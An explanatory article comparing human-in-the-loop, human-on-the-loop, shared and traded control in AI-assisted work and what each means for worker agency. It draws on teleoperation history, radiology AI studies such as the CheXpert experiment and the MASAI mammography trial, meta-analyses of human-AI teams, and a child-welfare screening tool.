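# Human-in-the-Loop, Human-on-the-Loop and Shared Control: What Each Does to Worker Agency in AI-Assisted Work

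## Three ways to divide control between worker and machine

Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and shared control are three designs for dividing a task between a person and an automated system. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must make or approve the decision before the work proceeds. In a human-on-the-loop design, the machine acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene or reverse its actions. In shared control, the person and the machine act on the same task at the same time, and their inputs jointly determine the result. Engineers developed these designs for remote manipulators and weapons. Employers now apply them, often without using these names, wherever artificial intelligence (AI) takes over part of a job, including in radiology, welfare offices, programming and ordinary correspondence.

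Much of the engineering literature is about which design makes the whole system safer or more accurate. But the choice also changes the worker's job, sometimes a great deal. Someone who used to decide cases may end up signing off on the machine's decisions or monitoring them on a screen.

### One letter under each design

Suppose an insurer must write to a policyholder whose kitchen has flooded, explaining that the policy covers the ruined floor but, on the usual reading, not the cabinets. A claims handler used to do all of this work. The insurer now also has a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that can read the claim file and write a passable letter.

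Under a human-in-the-loop design, the model might open the file, choose a partial refusal, draft the letter and put it in the handler's queue. If the handler does nothing, no letter goes out. The handler can approve the draft, change it or refuse it. Changing or refusing it is an override, which means that a person rejects, changes or reverses what the machine recommends or does.

A human-on-the-loop design removes the queue. The model drafts and sends each letter while the handler watches a screen on which dozens pass every hour. The insurer may build in a delay of, say, thirty minutes, during which the handler can pull a letter back. After that, the handler can only send a second letter correcting the first. If the handler does nothing, the letter goes out, whereas the queue would have held it.

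Few offices write letters under shared control, where the handler and the model change the same paragraph at the same time. As the handler types a sentence about the cabinets, the model alters the wording to match the policy. The handler types over the alteration, and the model adjusts again. They may end up with a paragraph that neither would have produced alone.

Traded control and decision support are easy to confuse with these three arrangements. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns, so only one is in control at any moment. For example, the model writes the opening and the payment figures, the handler writes the refusal, and the model then writes the instructions for an appeal. A decision support system informs or advises a person but does not act. In this case, the handler writes and sends the letter, and the model only flags that the policy excludes fitted furniture.

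| Arrangement | Who starts the letter | Who can stop it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop, by approval | The model | The handler, by refusing or simply not approving | Before it goes out |
| Human-in-the-loop, with decision support | The handler | The handler | Any time before sending |
| Human-on-the-loop | The model | The handler, by stepping in | During the delay; later, only a correction is possible |
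| Shared control | Either | Each can counter the other's wording | Continuously, while the text takes shape |
| Traded control | Whoever has the first turn | Whoever has the current turn | During that turn or at the handover |

Sending is a single act, so even a letter that a worker and a machine write together needs a rule about who sends it. Workplaces mix designs in this way, using one for drafting and another for sending, and a single label for the whole job can hide this.

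### From robots on the Moon to letters in an office

The idea of a person supervising a machine rather than steering it can be traced fairly precisely to *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967), which examined how someone on Earth could operate a mechanical arm on another world. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and at least 188 seconds to travel to Mars and back. Operators facing such a delay tend to make one small move, wait to see the result, and then make the next. This method is accurate, but each move adds a full delay, so twenty moves on Mars would mean more than an hour of waiting.

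Ferrell and Sheridan's remedy was to give the distant machine a little independence, an arrangement they called supervisory control. A computer at the remote site would handle routine feedback, such as stopping the hand when it touched something. The person would set a series of subgoals, adjust the machine's settings and, if necessary, guide the arm directly. To argue for keeping the person involved, they gave the example of a gripper that must move one block past another on a ten-by-ten grid. A computer that searched every arrangement of gripper and blocks would have to consider two million possible states. If the person first breaks the job into two steps (move the obstructing block, then the other one), each step involves only 20,000 states, which makes the problem small enough for the machine to solve.

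The same article describes an early experiment by S. G. McCandlish, a researcher in the same laboratory. McCandlish simulated a manipulator on a computer and let practised operators hand parts of a block-moving task to automatic routines. The aim was to finish with as few commands as possible. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but not at first. Operators did worse on the part they still had to do by hand, because they used the routines to make the job easier rather than to improve their score. When a routine was unreliable, they kept calling up the display to check that the system was still working. This was only one simulated task, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that designers do not control how people use the help they are given.

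Supervisory control can also describe work on Earth. In a later chapter on research needs for space, Sheridan compared it to a boss directing and monitoring a human subordinate, and added that the subordinate, person or machine, need not be remote. By this account, a claims handler watching outgoing letters is also exercising supervisory control.

Supervisory control is a broad notion, though, and researchers soon needed to divide it. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were using the term "shared control" in the early 1970s, according to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues. The lasting distinction between sharing and trading control came from Sheridan and Verplank's report on underwater robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They defined shared control as the person and computer being active at the same time,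 and traded control as their being active at different times. When sharing control, the computer can reduce the person's effort or extend what the person can do. When control is traded to the computer, it can serve as a backup or replace the person entirely.

Trading control requires a handover, which sharing control avoids. T. L. Brooks was then building an experimental manipulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose operator could take control from the computer by pulling on the control arm. At that moment the operator's arm and the robot's arm were usually in different positions, so the system needed a transitional state to resolve the mismatch before the operator could continue. Similarly, a handler who takes over a half-written letter must first find out what promises it already contains.

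Military planning made the loop terms familiar. In 2009 the US Air Force published its *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*. According to Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009), the Air Force expected people to increasingly monitor situations instead of deciding or taking part, while keeping the authority and ability to override. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined the categories in a form many people still use. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input.

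Human Rights Watch, however, counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, because the supervision was so limited that nobody was effectively in charge. In other work too, whether a person is on the loop depends partly on facts that aren't on an organisation chart, such as how many letters appear on the screen each minute. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, a 2025 paper on responsibility for such systems, gives the standard civilian definition, in which people on the loop "intervene only when necessary", which requires someone to notice when that is.

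### Shared control in the strict sense

By 2018, engineers were using "shared control" to describe driving aids, surgical robots, wheelchairs steered by brain signals and many other systems, often without defining the term. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) proposed a common definition. It requires the person and robot to be "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle" to perform a dynamic task that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances.

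In that definition, "congruently" means that both parties are active at the same time. A perception-action cycle is the loop of sensing a situation, acting on it and sensing the result, and both parties must take part in it. A dynamic task is one whose state keeps changing, such as keeping a car in its lane. Either party must also be able to do the task alone, which excludes, for instance, the stability systems in high-performance aircraft that make corrections too fast for any pilot.

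The definition also rules out full automation and purely manual work, as one would expect. More interesting are three exclusions closer to office life:

- Traded control fails because the parties are not active together. A person who leaves the loop and comes back later is trading.
- Simple warning systems fail because they help the person perceive and do nothing about the action.
- Decision support fails for the same reason. It may feed information into a shared controller, but it does not complete the cycle by itself.

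Abbink and colleagues apply shared control to plans and decisions as well as physical movements such as steering. The result may differ from what either the person or the robot would have chosen alone. In their example, a wheelchair's user and its software both act on the decision to turn at the next suitable place. They also quote an earlier definition by Sheridan, in which a person shares control by directly controlling some variables while supervising others, but they note that it doesn't make clear which variables those are. Their own, stricter definition has the advantage that one can check whether a given tool meets it.

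None of the office tools that vendors sell as "collaborative" can literally meet the definition of shared control, because Abbink and colleagues define a robot as something that acts physically on its surroundings. Most also fail a fairer test that drops the physical requirement and keeps the one about timing. A chat assistant that produces a draft, waits for comments and produces another draft is trading control. A program that puts suggestions in the margin is decision support. An AI agent (a system that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) that stops to ask permission is human-in-the-loop. A tool that lets the worker edit a plan while the agent is carrying it out comes closer to shared control, as does autocorrect that changes a word while the worker is still typing the sentence.

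The wording matters because Abbink and colleagues hope shared control will keep a person aware, moment by moment, of what the machine is doing and where its abilities end. That awareness is supposed to come from the person and machine acting together, so a vendor whose product has them take turns cannot assume the same benefit by calling the control "shared".

Research on shared control offers little guidance for office work. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control and shared autonomy from 2020 to 2024. The largest groups dealt with assistive robots (49 papers), general manipulation (46) and medical robots (35), and only four papers used language as the means of control. These counts show where methods and experience have built up, but the reviewers searched only general robotics venues, so they could have missed research on shared control of documents.

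### What "human-in-the-loop" leaves open

Human-in-the-loop was a loose term from the start, unlike shared control, which vendors stretch. It covers both a doctor who makes a diagnosis with an AI system's advice and an automated process that runs by itself until it needs a signature. Both fit the definition because nothing happens until a person decides or approves, but the two jobs have very little in common.

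Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) make this their central complaint in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*. They compare two systems. The first recommends videos and accepts people's corrections, but still chooses what to show. The second assists a physician who has prescribed oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain. It suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes, and she can either change the prescription or reply that the pain is acute and comes first. They would keep "human-in-the-loop" for the first system, where the machine decides and people contribute, and call the second "AI-in-the-loop", since the physician decides and her practice would exist without the machine.

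The proposal is sensible, but other researchers make the same distinction differently. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education*, a 2025 paper on software that pulls data out of research articles, calls an arrangement AI-in-the-loop if people do most of the work, and human-in-the-loop if the AI system does most of it and people validate it. The two tests can give different results. With the software in that paper, the AI system does most of the work by making the first pass, but a researcher can then check every data point and makes the final decision.

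Other papers use "human-in-the-loop" even more broadly. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that the term often refers to training, where people's input improves the model, and uses "algorithm-in-the-loop" for cases where the machine recommends and the person decides. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) applies "human-in-the-loop" to human oversight at any stage from data collection to everyday use. By that standard, someone who labelled photographs of flooded kitchens years ago could count as a human in the loop for the insurer's letter.

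In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. This definition excludes designers and data labellers but includes many people whom others would place on the loop. They deliberately did not require the person to be effective, because they wanted to study laws that put people into automated processes without making sure that those people can do anything useful.

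They also point out that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. Every passenger operates a modern elevator if operating means choosing the floor, but nobody does if it means moving the car up and down. Similarly, a handler who approves each of the insurer's letters is in the loop of sending them, but if someone else has already configured the model to treat cabinets as excluded, the handler may be outside the loop in which the insurer decides what its policies cover.

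AI agents have made the version in which a person signs off more common. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, describe work in which the AI system makes most routine decisions and calls on a person when risk, uncertainty or company policy requires it. They argue that people may misread or rely too much on AI that advises them, whereas the danger with AI that drives the process is that it takes wrong actions. This distinction seems too tidy, because the person who signs is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. After approving two hundred sound letters, for example, a handler has less reason to check the next one against the policy.

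Cheng and Cheng also suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that the system can safely automate them. They may be right, but this proposal makes automation bias matter more. A long run of approvals looks the same whether the handler read every letter or none of them, and the proposal would treat it as evidence for removing the handler.

### Five questions about a worker's agency

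Knowing the name of the design, then, does not settle what the worker has left. Worker agency, as a term for that remainder, has five parts, and each answers a separate question:

1. Who has the authority to decide?
2. Whose input actually changes the result?
3. Who feels in control?
4. Who keeps the skill to do the work unaided?
5. Who chose the arrangement?

Research on job autonomy, most of it much older than modern AI, explains why the division of control matters. In 1979 the sociologist Robert Karasek used national surveys of workers in Sweden and the United States to study what he called decision latitude, which combines a worker's authority to make decisions with the chance to use skill on the job. Workers who faced heavy demands and had little latitude reported the most exhaustion and depression. Heavy demands were less strongly associated with these symptoms among workers who had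 more latitude. The surveys could not prove that working conditions caused the symptoms, but the pattern became one of the standard ideas in the study of work and health. It gives some reason to worry about a handler who must clear more letters an hour while deciding less about each.

J. Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham approached the matter from motivation. Their theory, which they tested in 1976 on 658 employees in 62 different jobs, treats autonomy as freedom in scheduling the work and choosing how to do it. Autonomy matters, they argued, because it lets people feel responsible for how things turn out. They even put it into a formula for how motivating a job is likely to be:

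Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Task identity means doing a whole piece of work from start to finish, and feedback means learning how well one did. Because the formula multiplies by autonomy, a job with none scores zero, however varied or important it is. But in 1987 Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris pooled the existing studies and found that adding up the five characteristics predicted outcomes at least as well as the formula did. So autonomy is probably one good feature among several, and the others still matter in a job that lacks it.

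Neither theory distinguishes between being allowed to make a decision and influencing it. In the jobs that Karasek, Hackman and Oldham had in mind, a worker who was free to decide something usually did decide it. When a machine prepares the decision, a worker may have the authority to change it but little influence over it, so authority and influence need separate questions. Karasek measured whether a job uses skill now, which doesn't show whether a worker who relies on a machine for years loses the ability to do the task without it.

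Psychologists call the feeling of causing and controlling an action the "sense of agency". They measure it with questionnaires or infer it from behaviour. In 2002, Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras had people press a key that set off a tone a quarter of a second later, then judge when each event happened. After a voluntary press, people judged the press and the tone to be closer together in time than they were. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger twitch instead, they judged the twitch and the tone to be further apart than they were. Many researchers have since used this compression of time as a measure of agency, though some argue that it reflects a belief about cause and effect in general.

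An earlier experiment, published by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley in 1999, resembles shared control. Two people moved a single computer mouse together and stopped it every so often on a picture. One was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced the stop. If the other person had heard the name of the pictured object a second or so before a forced stop, they tended to rate the stop as intended. The experiment was small, with around fifty students, but it shows why asking workers whether they feel in control cannot establish whether they actually have control.

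Of the five questions, engineers pay the least attention to who chose the arrangement, because the designer or employer has usually chosen it before any experiment begins. Surveys can measure what workers would prefer, and the Human Agency Scale grades tasks by how much human involvement workers want, but workers can prefer an arrangement without having had a say in choosing it.

The answers can differ sharply, as a case in Crootof and colleagues' article shows. Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes the car while the driver supervises. US safety regulators found sixteen instances in which the software switched itself off less than one second before an impact. From that moment the driver had complete authority over the car but almost no influence on what happened next, since a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in a second and the driver would need most of that second to understand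 the situation. Nobody recorded whether these drivers felt in control. However skilled they were, they had no time to use their skill. Tesla, not the driver, had designed the handover. Crootof and colleagues observe that adding a person in this way sets the person up to fail and to be blamed.

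## Radiologists: AI advice on every case, or AI sorting the cases

Unlike the drivers in the Autopilot crashes, radiologists can study an X-ray for several minutes, and no diagnosis goes out until they have made up their minds. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was time to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals have mostly kept their radiologists and added AI as an adviser.

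An AI system can keep radiologists in the loop by advising them, or by sorting cases so that they spend more of their time on the images that seem to need their attention. Researchers have tested advice in an experiment on chest X-rays, and sorting (combined with some advice) in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening.

### Advice on every X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists diagnose patients from a set of 324 old cases at Stanford's health system (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They first released their results in 2023 and revised them in August 2026.

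Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with AI predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions came from CheXpert, an academic program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several diseases. The radiologists knew that CheXpert uses only the image, and they saw fifty examples of its output before they started. For each disease, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, and they said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

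Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so the researchers mainly compared each radiologist's own readings across conditions. Most (159) read different cases in each condition. Another 33 read the same sixty cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget what the AI had predicted. The remaining 35 read fifty cases without AI and then again with it.

Judging accuracy was harder because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case and used their average opinion as the standard. "Accurate" therefore means close to the specialists' average opinion, which could be wrong about the patient. The results held up under several other definitions of the standard.

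The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. CheXpert was more accurate on these than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with the finding and one without, it would assign the higher probability to the one who has it about 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its prediction and the radiologist's own reading would have raised this to 88%.

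When shown the AI's predictions, the radiologists moved their estimates 18.3% closer to them and spent about 4% longer on each case, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4.0%, which suggests that they had useful information CheXpert lacked. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if they don't.

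AI advice didn't change radiologists' average performance because its gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Radiologists improved when CheXpert gave a disease a probability near zero, and got worse when it gave an intermediate probability. The advice also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed those who were confident that a disease was absent. The harm is odd because extra information should not, on average, hurt someone who uses it properly.

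### Two mistakes in using a second opinion

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two mistakes. Radiologists underweighted the AI's prediction relative to their own reading, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although CheXpert had processed the same X-ray they were reading.

The researchers' model works with odds, which are the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

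log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The AI factor is how much more often this prediction occurs in patients with the disease than in those without it. Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives both terms full weight (b = d = 1) and works out the AI factor among patients who look the same to the radiologist. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. In that model, radiologists worked out the factor as if they had not yet seen the X-ray.

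Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then predicts 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, which is six times the odds for patients overall. If the AI's prediction were entirely separate evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds of 1 to 4 by six, which gives 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%.

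But the AI's prediction may be based largely on the same shadow. A prediction of 40% is high for an average patient, whose X-ray shows nothing, but it may be low for someone who has a shadow like this one and is ill. Suppose that, among patients to whom this radiologist gives a 20% chance of disease, the AI predicts 40% half as often for those with the disease as for those without it. The radiologist should then halve the odds of disease from 1:4 to 1:8, which is a probability of 11%.

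| How the radiologist uses the AI's 40% | If it is separate evidence | If it overlaps with the radiologist's own |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20% | 20% |
| Combines it correctly | 60% | 11% |
| Only underweights it (b = 0.26, d = 1) | 28% | 17% |
| Only ignores the overlap (b = d = 1) | 60% | 60% |
| Makes both mistakes (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) | 32% | 32% |

Underweighting the AI's prediction wastes information but does no harm by itself, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap is worse because it can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. In the right-hand column, the AI's prediction should reassure the radiologist but makes them more worried, which leaves them further from the truth than they would be without AI.

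The example also suggests that telling radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire. If this radiologist learned to give the prediction full weight but still ignored the overlap, the estimate would rise from 32% to 60%, further from the correct answer of 11%.

Real assessments fit this account reasonably well. In 22.5% of them, the account predicts that ignoring the overlap will push the radiologist in the wrong direction, and AI advice did increase the average error in that group, by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, it predicts that the radiologist will move in the right direction without going too far, and there the average error fell by 0.095. But the researchers inferred both mistakes from the pattern of estimates, so they cannot tell whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works.

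### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

If advice often goes wrong, a hospital could decide case by case who should make the diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues compared diagnosis by the AI alone, by the radiologist alone, and by the radiologist with the AI's prediction. In their scheme, the AI processes every X-ray first, and a rule assigns the case to one of these three options based on the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at zero, and varied the cost of missing a disease.

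For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best rule gives almost everything to the AI if a missed case costs less than $100, which seems very low. As the cost rises, the rule sends more cases to radiologists, up to 51%, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction. This is because the AI alone did better than an assisted radiologist when its prediction was near zero, and radiologists did better unassisted when its prediction was uncertain. The two together were the best choice in only a few cases. The researchers conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

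They add that this result depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining the evidence. If radiologists combined it perfectly, it would be best to give them the AI's prediction in many more cases. The analysis also considers one disease at a time, while a real patient may have several. And it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases in the same way after learning that the AI had taken the easy ones, but they might not.

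Under this scheme, a radiologist who receives a case without a prediction would rely entirely on professional judgement, the use of trained discretion on a particular case. The radiologist would have no recommendation to follow or resist, and would also get to practise reading unaided. But nobody would exercise judgement on the cases that the AI decides. Suppose CheXpert puts the probability of a cloudy lung at 3%, while the patient's file describes three weeks of fever and coughing. A radiologist who read the file might look at the image again, but CheXpert doesn't use the file, and under the rule no radiologist would open it.

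The radiologists would also lose some say over their work, since someone else's rule would determine which cases they read and keep them from seeing AI predictions the hospital already has. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy and time, but not what radiologists would think of this arrangement.

A single rule for all radiologists may not be ideal either, as 48% of them improved with AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same 227 people using fifteen findings instead of two. Those who were less accurate without AI tended to gain more from it. Among people of similar skill, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also tended to gain more. Accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point on average, and by roughly another half point for those who were one standard deviation better calibrated. Still, it makes sense that people who know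 how often they are wrong are better at deciding when to take advice.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the X-ray experiment, has since argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician-scientist Eric Topol. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. He and Topol propose three models:

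- **AI first:** The AI prepares the case, for example by gathering the clinical context from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first:** The radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI then writes the report and recommends follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest.

The sequential models are forms of traded control, and they leave the interpretation to the radiologist. But the AI-first model carries a less obvious risk, because an AI system would decide which parts of the clinical history radiologists see first, and that history gave them an advantage over CheXpert. If the AI's summary leaves out a cough, the radiologist may never know to ask about it. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test their models in pilot programmes that measure radiologists' satisfaction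 as well as accuracy.

### What happens after years of advice

An experiment shows how radiologists treat a tool that is fairly new to them, and they may treat it differently as they use it more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans at a large academic health system as it introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed the radiologist where to look.

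In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have gradually stopped checking, and the researchers cannot yet tell which. The patient death rate stayed about the same after the AI was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but many other things affect that rate.

Even after five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Although they all had the same authority to disagree, the AI's influence on a diagnosis depended heavily on who read the scan.

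### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Swedish breast cancer screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to the usual double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the routing rule:

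| AI risk score | Radiologists reading | What else the AI provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | Nothing beyond the score |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 (high) | Two | Marks on suspicious areas |
| Top of the high group, about 1% of all mammograms | Two | Marks, and a flag for extra-high risk |

So MASAI combined sorting with advice. Radiologists could see the risk score while they read. The marks were hidden at first, and the researchers told radiologists to switch them on only at the end of a reading, after looking for themselves.

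A radiologist, not the AI, decided whether to recall each woman for further examination, and could first refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists or ask for better images. Every case therefore met the definition of human-in-the-loop.

The radiologists also used their authority rather than merely signing off on the AI's output. The researchers had instructed them to recall every woman in the extra-high group unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the group and did not call back about 400 women.

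Even so, Hernström and colleagues write that they wanted the AI's scores to create a "beneficial bias" in radiologists. A low score would make them less inclined to raise a false alarm, and a high score would make them less likely to miss a cancer. A radiologist who sees a score of 2 next to a mammogram has the same authority as before, but isn't making quite the same judgement.

The other big change was that one radiologist usually made a decision that two would normally have shared. Only 7.2% of the mammograms in the AI group received a score of 10, so a single radiologist read nearly all the others.

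The final results come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the figures for detection and workload from Hernström and colleagues:

| Outcome | With AI | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
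| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They tend to be aggressive, so their number is an important test of a screening method. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the method narrowly met that goal, but the data do not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The increase in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), and false alarms did not increase.

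Radiologists made 44% fewer readings. This counts readings, not hours, but breast radiologists are scarce and the saving is clearly large. Many Swedish regions have begun introducing the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial did not measure the radiologists' agency. Its published outcomes cover cancers, recalls and workload, and do not show whether the sixteen radiologists felt more or less in control, missed the second reader, or would have chosen the arrangement. The recall figures show that radiologists often disagreed with the AI. This is useful evidence about their influence, but influence is only one of the five parts of agency.

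Radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it in MASAI, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the X-ray experiment. The trial had no group in which the AI only sorted mammograms and gave no advice, so nobody can tell how much the sorting and the advice each contributed. The radiologists also had twenty months to get used to the system, and they found out what happened to the women they recalled. Hernström and colleagues think this may be why the increase in detected cancers grew from 20% in their interim analysis to 29% at the end.

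*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI served as an independent third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading. It keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' first judgement, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings they do.

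### When people and AI do better together

Radiology could be a special case, so it helps to look at other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so the analysis reflects the period just before generative AI (systems that produce text or images) became common in such research.

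To compare very different tasks, the researchers expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much performance normally varies. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

The combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two when people had to choose between fixed options, as in a diagnosis, and 0.19 above it when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results involved creative tasks, which is too few to be confident that the gain is real, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

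It mattered even more who was better alone. If the person was, the combination beat both by 0.46. If the AI was, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One set of experiments in the analysis illustrates this with an AI system that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
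| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for correcting the AI. This fits the X-ray experiment, where the AI outperformed most of the radiologists. It is also consistent with Martin's finding that weaker radiologists gained more, because he compared their assisted work with their own unassisted work, not with the AI's.

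In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The analysis is therefore strong evidence about advice but weak evidence about sorting or dividing the work. Only three experiments divided a task between the person and the AI in advance, and their gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

Since then, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern is much the same even though the AI is more capable. People scored 0.53 higher with AI than without it. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

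Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which supports giving them separate roles. The researchers warn that this is only an association, and that the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also excluded papers that measured people's experience of the work but not their performance, so the results are little help in judging whether people like working this way.

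People may also need a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy (2025)* re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the AI explained its advice and people then found out whether it had been right. They tended to do worse when people got explanations without this feedback. A radiologist who hears what happened to recalled patients can learn which of the AI's warnings deserve attention.

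AI advice can help under the right conditions, even when the AI is more accurate than the person. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy (2026)*, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves, and people working with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone. The researchers attribute this to people's skill at getting useful answers from the AI, checking them for errors and judging how far to rely on them. CheXpert, in contrast, gave radiologists a probability that they could not ask questions about.

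## Child-welfare screeners and insurance reviewers: a formal right to overrule

CheXpert gave radiologists a number and left the diagnosis to them. Public agencies and insurers make decisions about families and patients in a similar way, with software producing a score or recommendation that an employee may reject. On paper, employees of a Pennsylvania county and two American health insurers all had some right to disagree with the software, but the results were very different. Their software is simpler than the AI of 2026, and most of the evidence dates from 2016 to 2023.

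### A score for calls about children

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for people who think a child is being abused or neglected. Staff either "screen in" a report, which sends an investigator to the family's home, or screen it out. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse, so staff mainly have a choice about reports of neglect, which are far more common. An investigation can protect a child but can also frighten a family that has done nothing wrong.

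Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says staff have used the software of that name since August 2016. The first version was a statistical model that drew on county records about everyone named in a report, including their dealings with courts, jails, welfare and mental health services. For each child, it estimated the chance of another report within two years if staff screened this one out, and the chance of a foster care placement within two years if they screened it in. It turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff only the highest score across both estimates and all the children in the report.

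The score therefore predicts what the child-welfare system will do later, but it does not show whether the allegation is true or whether the child is safe now.

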